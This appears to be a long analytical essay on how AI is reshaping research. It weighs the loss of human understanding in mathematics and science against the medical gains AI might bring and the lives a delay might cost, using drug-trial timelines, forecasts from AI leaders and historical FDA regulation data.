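The 4.63% figure compares distances, and a single unusual paper sets the distance in each sample, so it doesn't mean that scientists study 4.63% fewer topics. It also compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers make up under 1% of the total, so science as a whole may not have narrowed. Papers that share a method might also look somewhat alike whatever their subject. But the pattern held in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields, and a separate measure of how evenly papers spread across topics gave the same result.

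The likely cause is that AI works best where data is plentiful, so scientists who use it gather there. Hao and colleagues found that where scientists adopted AI was linked to the availability of data, but hardly to funding priorities or a topic's popularity. So people chose all these research questions themselves, but their tools still influenced where the field went. This loss of control is subtler than taking orders from a machine, and making a named researcher answer for each question wouldn't prevent it.

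Scientists who build on the same AI paper also seem to engage less with each other's work. Two papers that build on the same AI paper are 22% less likely to cite each other than two that build on the same non-AI paper. This matters if scientific communities come to understand things partly by arguing about them.

Hao and colleagues can't show that AI caused any of this, and most of their evidence predates today's language models. Heidari and Mohseni accept that a more capable AI might widen the range by deliberately varying its methods and assumptions.

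### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is the clearest current example of a field where findings arrive faster than people can understand them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that most results took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include claims of major advances, including one on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem connected to prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who had done this would receive an "instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics.

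OpenAI had translated about 300 of the results into Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. A successful check shows that the conclusion follows from the formal version of the problem, but somebody still has to confirm that this version matches the problem mathematicians cared about.

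The results without such checks are less secure. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October because a sign error broke the argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. These corrections were quick, but Tom's Hardware reports that researchers expect the full check to take years. Some researchers found explanations that made no sense and results that other people had already proved.

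Even a correct proof may teach mathematicians little. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reports that OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families and didn't publish the prompts.

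Mathematicians are divided over OpenAI's release of full or partial solutions to 372 mathematical problems. Terence Tao, one of the best known, shared a statement from a group that supports human mathematics. The statement called the release a show of power rather than scholarship and urged researchers to stop working with OpenAI, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. Others expect the results to speed up discovery and open new directions.

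Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says the release has wiped out the research programmes of some early-career mathematicians. He also accuses OpenAI of using his ideas in an earlier proof, which OpenAI denies. His concern still deserves attention, because these mathematicians would have to understand the machine's proofs in ten years.

So far, though, mathematicians haven't lost any understanding. Nobody understood these proofs before the release either, and anyone who works through one will know more than before. But the gap between verified and understood findings has grown, and Heidari and Mohseni propose using this gap as an indicator of how far a field depends on AI. They want papers to state whether any human can explain why an AI-found result holds, and whether an argument relies on results that nobody can explain. A field that kept such labels could count the verified results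 that nobody yet understands.

The rate at which the backlog grows matters more than its size on any one day. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that AI adds 300 verified theorems a month and mathematicians come to understand 50 of them. The backlog of theorems they don't understand then grows by 250 a month.

It is hard to decide when a result counts as understood. Heidari and Mohseni's standard for an AI-generated proof includes reproducing the argument without the AI and applying its methods to new problems. A seminar could test most of this. OpenAI says it will fund workshops on understanding major AI-produced results, and the organisers could record which proofs people managed to explain and how long it took.

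### From individual skills to a community's power to correct

Losing a skill often does no harm. Researchers who rely on statistical software can still notice an implausible result, run the analysis in another program or ask a statistician. Losing the ability to debug is more worrying because debugging is a way of checking work, and Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in that skill.

Professionals can also maintain skills they no longer use in their daily work. Goedecke points out that doctors already spend a lot of time on courses, and suggests that software engineers may one day need to spend 20% of their time studying their own code. Scientists could do something similar, but spending a fifth of their time this way would leave less for new research and add to the delay that critics of human leadership complain about.

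None of these experiments can establish whether a whole community could still correct a faulty AI. The tests of programmers and doctors measure little beyond whether people notice mistakes, which is only part of being able to correct them. A community may also need only a few people with a given skill. If 50 of a field's 5,000 researchers could diagnose a failure in the system everyone uses, the average researcher's skill could fall a long way without much danger. But even if every researcher passed a skills test, the field might have too few people to check what the AI produces, or nobody with the authority to switch it off.

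These studies are also very short. The Trio task took 35 minutes and the Polish comparison covered six months, while a field replaces its researchers over decades. A bigger danger is that researchers who trained before AI will retire and be replaced by people who have never worked without it. To test for that, a field would have to periodically plant errors in its AI's output and see who notices, or remove the system for a month and see what work stops.

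Hao and colleagues' publication records are the closest thing to long-run evidence. Teams that used AI had 31% fewer junior scientists on average than teams that didn't (1.99 against 2.89), but only 11% fewer established scientists. If AI is replacing the junior members, fields are training fewer of the people who would later have to question it. But junior scientists who used AI were more likely to later lead projects, and did so 1.37 years sooner. Publication records can't show whether they learned faster or became leaders without the practice that earlier leaders had.

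## How much sooner AI could bring cures

Patients might accept some loss of scientific skill if AI brought a cure ten years sooner. But AI saves the most time at the start of drug development, and most of the waiting comes later.

### From target to patient

Most drugs start with a target, usually a protein whose activity helps cause a disease. Researchers look for a molecule that changes what the protein does, adjust it until it seems strong and safe enough, and test it on cells and animals. The drug then goes through three phases of trials in people and a review by a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). After that, somebody still has to make the drug, pay for it and get it to patients.

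OpenAI estimates that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from a target to US approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) gives 12 to 15 years from research to approval. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that a typical candidate spends 7 to 8 of those years in the regulatory pipeline, which is mostly human trials and review. Subtracting his figure from 12 to 15 years leaves roughly 4 to 8 years for everything before the trials. The FDA's figures for the three phases below come from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

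| Stage | Usual length | Share that moves on | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, molecule, cell and animal tests | roughly 4 to 8 years | no figure | thinking, then living cells and animals |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20 to 100 people | several months | about 70% | volunteers and how their bodies react |
| Phase 2: signs of benefit, up to several hundred patients | several months to 2 years | about 33% | patients and the course of the disease |
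| Phase 3: comparison with alternatives, 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | about 25% to 30% | recruitment and the course of the disease |
| Review | about half a year in one recent priority case | no figure | institutions |
| Delivery | no general figure | no figure | factories, insurers and clinics |

The three phases together take between two and seven years, so some of Amodei's 7 to 8 years is probably spent planning trials, finding patients and waiting for decisions.

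The search for a molecule is mostly thinking, and AI already makes it much faster. OpenAI's *How a researcher uses Codex and ChatGPT* (2026) describes César de la Fuente's laboratory, which scans the genomes of living and extinct organisms for molecules that might kill microbes. The lab's own deep-learning models can cut the initial search from years to hours, while ChatGPT and Codex help its members with hypotheses, code and analysis. OpenAI is advertising its products here, but the lab has also published its work in journals. NIH's *AI tool could speed antibiotic development* covers a tool for designing antibiotics that de la Fuente and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May.

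After the search, the lab has to confirm that the molecule kills the microbe at a dose that doesn't harm human cells. Chemists may need to improve the molecule. Other tests show how quickly microbes become resistant and how the molecule moves through the body, and somebody has to find a reliable way to manufacture it. Trials in patients can begin only after these steps.

### What a faster search saves

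Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, including 4 years of discovery, and AI makes discovery ten times faster. The 4 years shrink to 0.4, so the total falls to 8.4 years, a cut of 30%. More generally, if discovery takes $D$ years, everything after it takes $C$ years, and AI speeds up discovery by a factor of $s$, the total is

$$T = \frac{D}{s} + C.$$

However large $s$ becomes, the total can't fall below $C$.

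How much time a tenfold speed-up of the early years saves depends on which sourced figures are used. If the whole process takes 12 years and trials and review take 8 of them, the total falls to the 8.4 years above. If the process takes 15 years and trials and review take 7, the 8 early years shrink to 0.8 and the total falls to 7.8 years, a cut of 48%. The saving is therefore between 3.6 and 7.2 years. Fiona Marshall, who runs biomedical research at Novartis, thinks AI could eventually take five years off the average discovery timeline, which is within that range, but that no algorithm can bypass human safety trials (Fortune, 2026).

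These calculations overstate how much time AI would save, because the early years include work on cells and animals. If that work takes up half of the 4 years in the first example and can't go any faster, the total is 10.2 years, a cut of only 15%.

The length of trials also affects how much human-led research delays treatment. Scientists can study how a new drug works during the seven or eight years that other people spend testing it. This delays nobody's treatment unless it takes staff or money from the trials or from the search for other drugs. The delay may therefore be much smaller than in a field like mathematics, where a result is ready to use as soon as somebody has checked it.

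### Fewer failed trials

Better candidates would also help, by reducing the number of drugs that fail before one works. Multiplied together, the FDA's pass rates give an overall success rate of 6% to 7%. OpenAI says one in ten drugs entering trials wins approval, and KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* puts the figure at around 12%. The estimates probably cover different drugs and periods, but in all of them the great majority of candidates fail.

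Biotech companies built around AI get 45% of their drugs through phase 2, compared with 29% for the whole industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*. These figures rest on limited data. If the gap is real and nothing else changes, an overall success rate of 10% would rise to about 15.5%.

If one new candidate for a disease enters trials each year and each has a 10% chance of success, the first success is on average the tenth candidate. At 15.5%, it comes between the sixth and the seventh, so the successful drug enters trials about three and a half years sooner. The tenfold faster search in the first example saved almost exactly as much time, and a field could have both gains. AI might also supply more candidates. With three a year at the higher success rate, the average wait for the successful drug would fall to a little over two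 years, if there were enough patients and money for three times as many trials.

This calculation assumes that each candidate's chance of success is independent of the others. But if they all target the wrong protein, they will all fail, however well AI has designed them. Greka (2026) argues in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology* that the bottleneck in drug development is finding the right target. She wants AI to predict how human cells respond to whatever causes a disease.

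Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* reports that a Stanford team used AI agents to search roughly 50,000 clinical trials for signs of a good drug target, in less than a week. Drugs were 48% more likely to reach the market if they targeted genes that are active mainly in one type of cell and behave like an on-off switch. That would raise a 10% success rate to about 15%. But this is a pattern in past trials, and such targets may be more common in diseases that are easier to treat. The researchers say their findings still need physical experiments and, eventually, trials in people.

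Other companies try to predict trial results. A Copenhagen start-up, BioinvestGPT, simulates patients who meet a trial's entry criteria and gives them a model of the drug. In July it gave Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials, and five of the six results known by October matched them. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in nine, so this is encouraging but not strong evidence.

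The miss was pelacarsen, a heart drug that failed after the simulation predicted it would succeed. Wrongly predicting that a drug will fail would be worse and much harder to discover, because the drug's maker might never run the trial that would show the error.

### The compressed century

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* contains the best-known optimistic forecast. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects medicine to make the progress that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100 years within five to ten years of such an AI's arrival. He thinks this could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan to about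 150 years.

Amodei borrows from economics the idea that more intelligence helps less when other ingredients are scarce, such as data and time for experiments. He adds that some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict, and that laws, unwilling people and physics also impose limits. He argues that AI will get around some of these obstacles over time, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces a slow test on animals.

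His main argument is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most of them are tools, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks a lack of talent holds them back, because the same few researchers often make several and because many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue lots of them at once. He guesses that it could make them at least ten times faster. He is very sceptical that it could deliver a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

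Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. When the benefit is small, researchers need a huge study to tell it from chance. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of patients needed, $n$, depends on the size of the effect, $\delta$, roughly as

$$n \propto \frac{1}{\delta^2},$$

so a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. He points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. If excellent drugs take about a year to get through trials and need only a few attempts, the whole process fits into a decade.

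The forecast depends heavily on this last step. If trials and review still take the 7 to 8 years he gives in his 2026 essay, one attempt takes most of the decade and leaves no time for a second that builds on it. The vaccines were also unusually quick to test, because during a pandemic thousands of volunteers are exposed to the virus within months. Testing whether a drug keeps cancer away for five years takes at least five years.

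Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, objects in Transformer, a publication about AI, that a drug which is more likely to work isn't any quicker to prove. Suppose a trial recruits 1,000 patients over two years and then follows the last of them for five, for a total of seven years. A drug with twice the effect might need only 250 patients, who could be recruited in six months, but the trial would still take five and a half years. Amodei, though, is counting on many drugs so effective that they might show their benefit early enough for regulators to act sooner.

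The 95% figure for cancer also goes beyond the trend he cites for it. He says cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. He may be right that AI will beat the trend, but compressing a century of progress at the current pace into less time would not achieve a 95% cut.

Amodei now puts more weight on regulation. In his June essay, he warns that without reform AI will "jam or overload" the approval system with new candidates. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would require before accepting AI predictions of toxicity and dose, simulated control groups, and surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for outcomes such as survival. The 12-year example supports his priorities, because halving the time for trials and review without any help from AI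 reduces the total to 8 years, compared with 8.4 years for a tenfold faster search.

In August he conceded on social media that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", Transformer reports. He thought most people now found talk of AI curing cancer deceptive.

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of AlphaFold. In April 2025 he said there was a good chance of curing or preventing many diseases, perhaps within the next decade, according to AIM Research's *DeepMind Says AI Is the Microscope of the Future*. More recently he has said that simulation could make drug discovery "1,000 times more efficient", according to Fortune (2026). If that meant a thousand times faster, the 12-year example would shrink to 8.0 years, less than five months shorter than with the tenfold speed-up. Hassabis expects a complete system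 for designing drugs in five to ten years but considers trials and regulation the harder challenge, according to the news site Hvylya. In a post this August, quoted in the blog entry *Cure all disease* (2026), he wrote that it was time for AI to "prove its unequivocal value" by helping to cure diseases like cancer.

### Whether intelligence is what medicine lacks

Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, hopes for delays in building superhuman AI, even though she has more reason than most people to want Amodei, her former mentor, to be right. She carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of cancer, and her mother, who has it too, developed breast cancer at 45. Surgeons recently removed Pierson's ovaries. She explained her reasons for wanting delays in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026.

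She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, "certainly not enough to bet my life on it". AI does best in settings like chess, where it can produce endless data, try anything and see exactly what happens. Cancer data is limited and comes from slow experiments, and researchers aren't allowed to experiment freely on patients. But she is certain AI will contribute to a cure, and thinks researchers have yet to make full use of the systems they have.

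Pierson would welcome more powerful AI if all it did was cure cancer, but she fears its other effects. One of her examples shows how those effects can also slow medicine. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, it temporarily stopped the model from answering most basic questions about biology because it feared people would use it to develop biological weapons. During that time, the model was less useful for cancer research than weaker, earlier models. A new AI may therefore bring cures more slowly than its abilities suggest if those abilities are too dangerous to release.

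In a passage that Transformer quotes, she says she is willing to "wait a little longer for a cure", even if that means losing her fertility and living with the risk for years. She is a rare example of someone at high risk who accepts a delay that healthy people might ask of her. But she can accept it only for herself, and she doubts that AI will bring a cure soon. If Amodei is right about the science, waiting could also mean she misses a cure that would otherwise have come in time.

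Emilia Javorsky is a physician who works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. In a podcast interview, Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026), she says that her father died of cancer more than ten years ago and that, when she checked the medical literature, the survival rate had hardly changed since. By some estimates, she says, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and now takes 73 days, yet the number of new treatments has stayed flat. Drug developers call the slowdown Eroom's Law, after Moore's Law with "Moore" spelt backwards.

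This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because more papers aren't the same as more intelligence. Amodei could say that medicine needs AI because nobody can read them all. The flat number of new treatments is a bigger problem for his claim that the rest of medicine mostly follows from a few great tools. He counts genome sequencing among those tools, and its cost has fallen by several orders of magnitude in a couple of decades. If such tools led to treatments quickly, the number of new drugs should have risen. He could reply that some newer drugs are much better than the old ones, but that is a weaker claim than his original one.

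Javorsky also argues that biology, unlike mathematics, has no basic rules from which a machine could work everything out. AI's recent successes in mathematics are therefore a poor guide to medicine. Researchers have to test a drug in patients to learn whether it helps them, whereas a computer can check a proof in an afternoon.

AlphaFold, the usual example of AI speeding up biology, worked because biologists had spent decades building a large, clean collection of protein structures and already knew how to check the answers, according to Transformer. Cancer researchers have no such collection, and cancer is more than 200 diseases. Biologists can't watch a patient's tumour cells evolve, because measuring what is inside a cell kills it. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, says it isn't practical to measure primate lifespans at scale.

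Amodei's answer is that AI would choose the experiments, direct people or robots to run them, and invent better instruments, as well as analyse old data. Some companies are already running large numbers of experiments to create training data. But Kimmel thinks industrial robots still struggle with the small decisions that laboratory work requires, and robots can't make an animal age faster. Both sides accept that experiments take time, but they disagree about how many rounds of slow experiments a cure needs, which nobody knows for most diseases. If Alzheimer's needs one eight-year round, AI could help people who are now in their sixties, but three rounds in sequence would take 24 years even with more capable AI.

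Javorsky adds that the race to superintelligence takes money from medicine, and she would rather support specialised medical AI and laboratory science. She says companies will spend more than $540 billion on the race in 2026, while the US National Cancer Institute has $7.2 billion a year. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since the institute is a single public agency and drug companies spend about $140 billion a year on human trials alone, according to KSL. Investors who gave up on data centres also might not fund cancer laboratories instead. Her argument is stronger for public money, since a government that expects superintelligence to cure cancer has an excuse to cut the research that patients need now.

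### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update* reports that in two phase 3 trials with 1,801 patients, the drug cleared or almost cleared the scalp in about three quarters of those with scalp psoriasis, compared with 7% and 13% of those on a placebo. After 16 weeks, more than 2.5 times as many patients had completely clear skin on zasocitinib as on deucravacitinib, an approved pill that acts on the same protein, according to dpa-AFX's *Takeda's Zasocitinib Shows Superior Skin Clearance In Phase 3 Psoriasis Trial* (2026). Takeda, which owns zasocitinib, expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

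These results are excellent, but they may not be strong evidence about AI. Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and AIAIAI.FYI notes that people dispute whether that makes it an AI drug. Its timetable is more informative. Takeda bought the drug in 2022, and at least four years will have passed before a decision, even though the drug works very well and a psoriasis treatment's effects can be seen within weeks. A drug for a disease in which effects take longer to appear would need more time.

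Rentosertib fits the label better, because its maker, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target as well as to design the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and can kill within a few years. In a 12-week phase 2a trial published in 2025, it significantly improved patients' lung capacity, according to The New York Times' *An AI-generated lung medicine may also 'cure' ageing, trial shows*. Phase 2a trials are early and small, so the drug still needs larger ones.

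This September Insilico published a second analysis of the same trial, using six "ageing clocks", AI models that estimate a person's biological age from proteins in the blood. NDTV Profit's *AI-Generated Drug Shows Early Signs Of Slowing Aging* reports that the estimated biological ages of patients on rentosertib were lower by about 2.6 to 6.2 years. The analysis covered only about 40 people, all of them ill, and Insilico hadn't designed the trial to study ageing. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the drug encouraging but said there hadn't yet been a definitive trial.

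If the clocks are accurate, they matter more than this one drug. Amodei thinks reliable measures of ageing may be what longevity research needs most, since blood tests over 12 weeks could then replace a trial that lasts decades. But scientists still disagree about what the clocks measure. To settle that, researchers must find out whether people whose clocks slow down live longer, which takes years.

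Other AI drugs have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but it did not get past an early trial. Bilodeau (2026) writes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that AI drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1 but may lose that advantage later. This would make sense if AI is better at chemistry than at biology. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe, which AI can learn about from large libraries of known compounds. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether acting on the chosen biological target treats the disease.

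### What the forecasters expect

Most published forecasts of AI's effect on medicine come from people who sell AI or run drug companies. Pierson, who recently advised on a survey of AI experts, says in The Atlantic that they generally expect slower progress than the leaders of AI laboratories do. These experts are more credible because they don't run AI companies, but they can know about AI without knowing how long a cancer trial takes.

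Hassabis had said that his company Isomorphic would have drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025, but in January he moved that to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). Drugs usually take 7 to 8 years from the start of trials to approval for patients, so one that enters trials at the end of 2026 would reach patients in 2033 or 2034. Only about one in ten gets that far. His forecast of cures for many diseases within a decade runs to 2035. Unless trials become much shorter, the drugs that could fulfil it have to enter trials by about 2028, before he expects his complete design system to be ready.

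Around the beginning of October, US health officials announced measures to speed up drug trials, KSL reports. One official said the measures could open a path for predictive AI in clinical development. Eric Kelsic, who runs the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI won't cure cancer but will "absolutely" be a critical part of how people cure all disease, though he didn't say when.

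## What a delay would cost in lives

If AI brings cures sooner, slowing it down means more people will die before those cures arrive. Some of the people who say this most plainly still want to slow AI down. In *Is it time for a pause?* (2023), the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that if it were up to her, she would slow AI development immediately and then slow it further. In *The costs of caution*, a post from the same year on their blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra and Piper describe what people would lose in such a slowdown.

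About 150,000 people die every day, and Cotra and Piper think sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. Tens of thousands of scientists and engineers now work on problems like these, and every field has useful questions that nobody has time to study. AI systems that could do their jobs might soon do the work of hundreds of millions of biomedical researchers, all better than the best humans, which would be more than a thousand times the present effort. Someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should therefore think there is a good chance of finding one within years of such AI arriving.

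The post's narrator has grandparents in their nineties, and faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. The narrator still wants to go slowly, because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seems too high.

One reader objected that extra researchers would help less and less, because cures would still wait for trials, manufacturing and distribution. Another replied that most of the gain would remain despite these delays. If AI arrived in 2035 and the cure took five more years, patients would have it in 2040 instead of 2200.

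That reply is reasonable, but the 160-year figure is easy to misuse. It is how much longer patients would wait for a cure if nobody ever built such AI. A one-year pause would move the cure from 2040 to 2041. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so on these dates a permanent ban could lead to 1.6 billion more deaths and a one-year pause to 10 million. The second number is still enormous, but it is the relevant one for most proposals to slow down.

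### Counting the deaths

A rough count for all diseases needs four numbers. Let $M$ be the number of people who die each year, $f$ the share of those deaths that AI-enabled medicine could prevent, $p$ the probability that it really would, and $t$ the number of years by which cures slip. The expected number of deaths from the delay is

$$N = M \times f \times p \times t.$$

Recent estimates put $M$ at about 62 million deaths a year, or 170,000 a day, somewhat above the figure in the post. Nobody knows the values of the other three variables. If $f$ and $p$ are both 0.5 and cures arrive a year later, the delay leads to 15.5 million deaths.

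The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were. The ranges are guesses.

| Factor | Low value | Deaths | High value | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths | 55 million | 13.8 million | 70 million | 17.5 million |
| Share preventable | 10% | 3.1 million | 90% | 27.9 million |
| Probability | 10% | 3.1 million | 90% | 27.9 million |
| Years that cures slip | 0.1 | 1.6 million | 10 | 155 million |

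The years of slippage matter most. The share and the probability can't exceed 1, so even certainty that AI would prevent every death would only raise the estimate from 15.5 million to 62 million. The slippage can be close to zero and has no upper limit. Setting the last three factors to their low values gives 62,000 deaths, and setting them to their high values gives about 500 million. Any single figure for deaths from a delay therefore depends on a strong assumption about how a pause in AI affects the date of a cure.

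The formula gives the same total if the cures arrive gradually, though a gradual rollout spreads the extra deaths from a delay over more years. If AI does produce the cures, the share of deaths it prevents might climb steadily from zero to a half over 20 years. A one-year delay would then lower that share by 2.5 percentage points in each of those years. That means 1.55 million more deaths a year, or 31 million in all. Halving this to allow for the chance that AI doesn't produce the cures gives 15.5 million again.

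### Years of life, queues and access

Life-years are a better measure of the loss than deaths, because medicine postpones some deaths for much longer than others. A drug that saves an 85-year-old from pneumonia may add three years, while a vaccine that saves a toddler may add seventy. If each of the 15.5 million people would have gained 10 years, the loss from the delay would be 155 million life-years. If AI could slow ageing itself and each would have gained 50 years, the loss would be 775 million.

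Counting lost life-years instead of deaths also gives more weight to the deaths of children. According to the Planned Obsolescence post, five million families lose a child under five each year. These children account for about 8% of all deaths. If each could have gained 60 years and everyone else 10, they would account for about a third of the lost life-years. But doctors already know how to prevent or treat many of the diseases that kill young children, so preventing a good part of that loss depends on money, clinics and clean water, and AI may do little to help.

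A pause in AI can delay cures even when clinical trials are slow, though people often say the trials would absorb it. If AI finds a drug in 2031 instead of 2030 and trials take eight years either way, patients get it in 2039 instead of 2038. The delay is smaller when other drugs are already waiting to be tested. If hospitals can start testing 40 new candidates a year and 100 are waiting, they have enough for two and a half years, so testing wouldn't slow down if AI's next candidates came a year late. Patients would still lose something if the late candidates were better than those in the queue and would have been tested first.

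Whether a pause delays cures by a year or hardly at all depends on whether medicine is short of good ideas or of capacity to test them. It may be short of ideas for Alzheimer's and of trial capacity for some cancers. More capable AI could also shorten the queue for trials. One commenter on the post imagines AI that can verify drugs without human trials, or that plans every step of a vaccine's manufacture and delivery. If AI could do this, a pause would delay cures by more than we would estimate from the current queue.

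Another commenter asks why the companies that own such systems would care for the poor and the sick, when people already die of curable diseases because they can't pay. Combination therapy made HIV a manageable disease in rich countries from 1996, but in 2003 most Africans who needed the drugs still couldn't get them. If a new cure always takes ten years to reach a poor country, a one-year pause still delays the cure there by a year. If the cure never arrives, the pause causes no extra deaths there, and $f$ should be lower. For the people who wait longest, getting a cure to them a year sooner is worth as much as inventing it a year sooner, so anyone who counts the deaths caused by a pause has the same reason to count the deaths caused by high prices.

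### What slower drug approval cost

Drug regulation is a good place to test this kind of reasoning, because economists have tried to measure how much both delay and haste harm patients.

The modern American system for approving drugs took shape after thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly outside the United States, where an FDA reviewer had refused to approve it. Congress responded in 1962 with a stricter law. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe, and now they also had to prove that it worked. Critics later blamed the law for a "drug lag", in which fewer new drugs reached American patients, and reached them later.

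The best-known estimate, in the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), compared the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs with the value of the good drugs they never got. Companies introduced about 42 drugs a year with a new active ingredient between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman concluded that the lost benefits greatly exceeded the savings, and that the net effect was like a 5% to 10% tax on all drug spending. According to a summary in the magazine Reason, he also considered the value of preventing another disaster like thalidomide through two more years of testing.

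We can't tell from Peltzman's numbers how many people died because of the law. He measured what drugs were worth to consumers, and some of the missing drugs may have been minor variants of old ones. The decline may also have had other causes. Chemists might have run out of easy discoveries, or thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more careful even without a new law. Economists who compared the United States with Britain found that research became less productive in Britain too, though less sharply, so the law probably caused only part of the American decline. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on Peltzman's study in the same journal, and he replied.

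His figures also show how a permanent slowdown differs from a pause. If research runs at a fraction $r$ of its former speed, then after $T$ years it has fallen behind by

$$t = (1 - r)\,T.$$

If the number of drugs is a fair measure of progress, a decade of research at 16 drugs a year instead of 42 leaves medicine more than six years behind. The gap grows to twelve years after two decades, whereas a pause delays progress only by the length of the pause.

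This matters for human-led progress because the practice would be permanent. If explaining earlier findings took a tenth of all research effort and contributed nothing to later discoveries, medicine would fall another year behind every decade, which would do as much harm as a one-year pause every ten years, indefinitely. Heidari and Mohseni's practical argument implies that the true figure is lower, since people who understand a treatment can fix it when it fails and may find the next one sooner. Still, even a slowdown too small to notice can eventually do more harm than a widely publicized moratorium.

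### What faster approval saved

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act to speed up drug approvals. Drug companies pay the FDA fees, which it uses to hire reviewers, and it commits to deciding faster. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that the faster decisions saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. It also estimated that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of no more than about 56,000 life-years.

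Philipson and colleagues call this second figure an extreme upper bound because they assumed that faster review caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Even on those assumptions, faster review saved at least three times as many life-years as were lost. In money, though, the smallest estimated gain is only slightly larger than the largest estimated loss. Philipson and Sun valued the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the loss of safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

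The upper bound on harm may be too low. Critics say that Philipson and his co-authors used the wrong data for withdrawn drugs, and they point to Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had led to 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If each case shortened a life by even one year, Vioxx alone did more harm than the upper bound for all withdrawn drugs combined.

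The Vioxx case doesn't show that faster review was a mistake. The clearest evidence against the drug came from large trials that reported after the FDA had approved it, so a few more months spent reading the original application might have changed nothing. Quicker action once the warnings appeared would have helped, so a stronger power to correct mistakes would have saved more people than a longer delay. Moving fast is much less dangerous when someone is watching the results and can withdraw the product.

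The pandemic is the most dramatic case for speed. *Peltzman Revisited* applies Peltzman's kind of analysis to recent policies and finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits" because it improved health and helped the wider economy.

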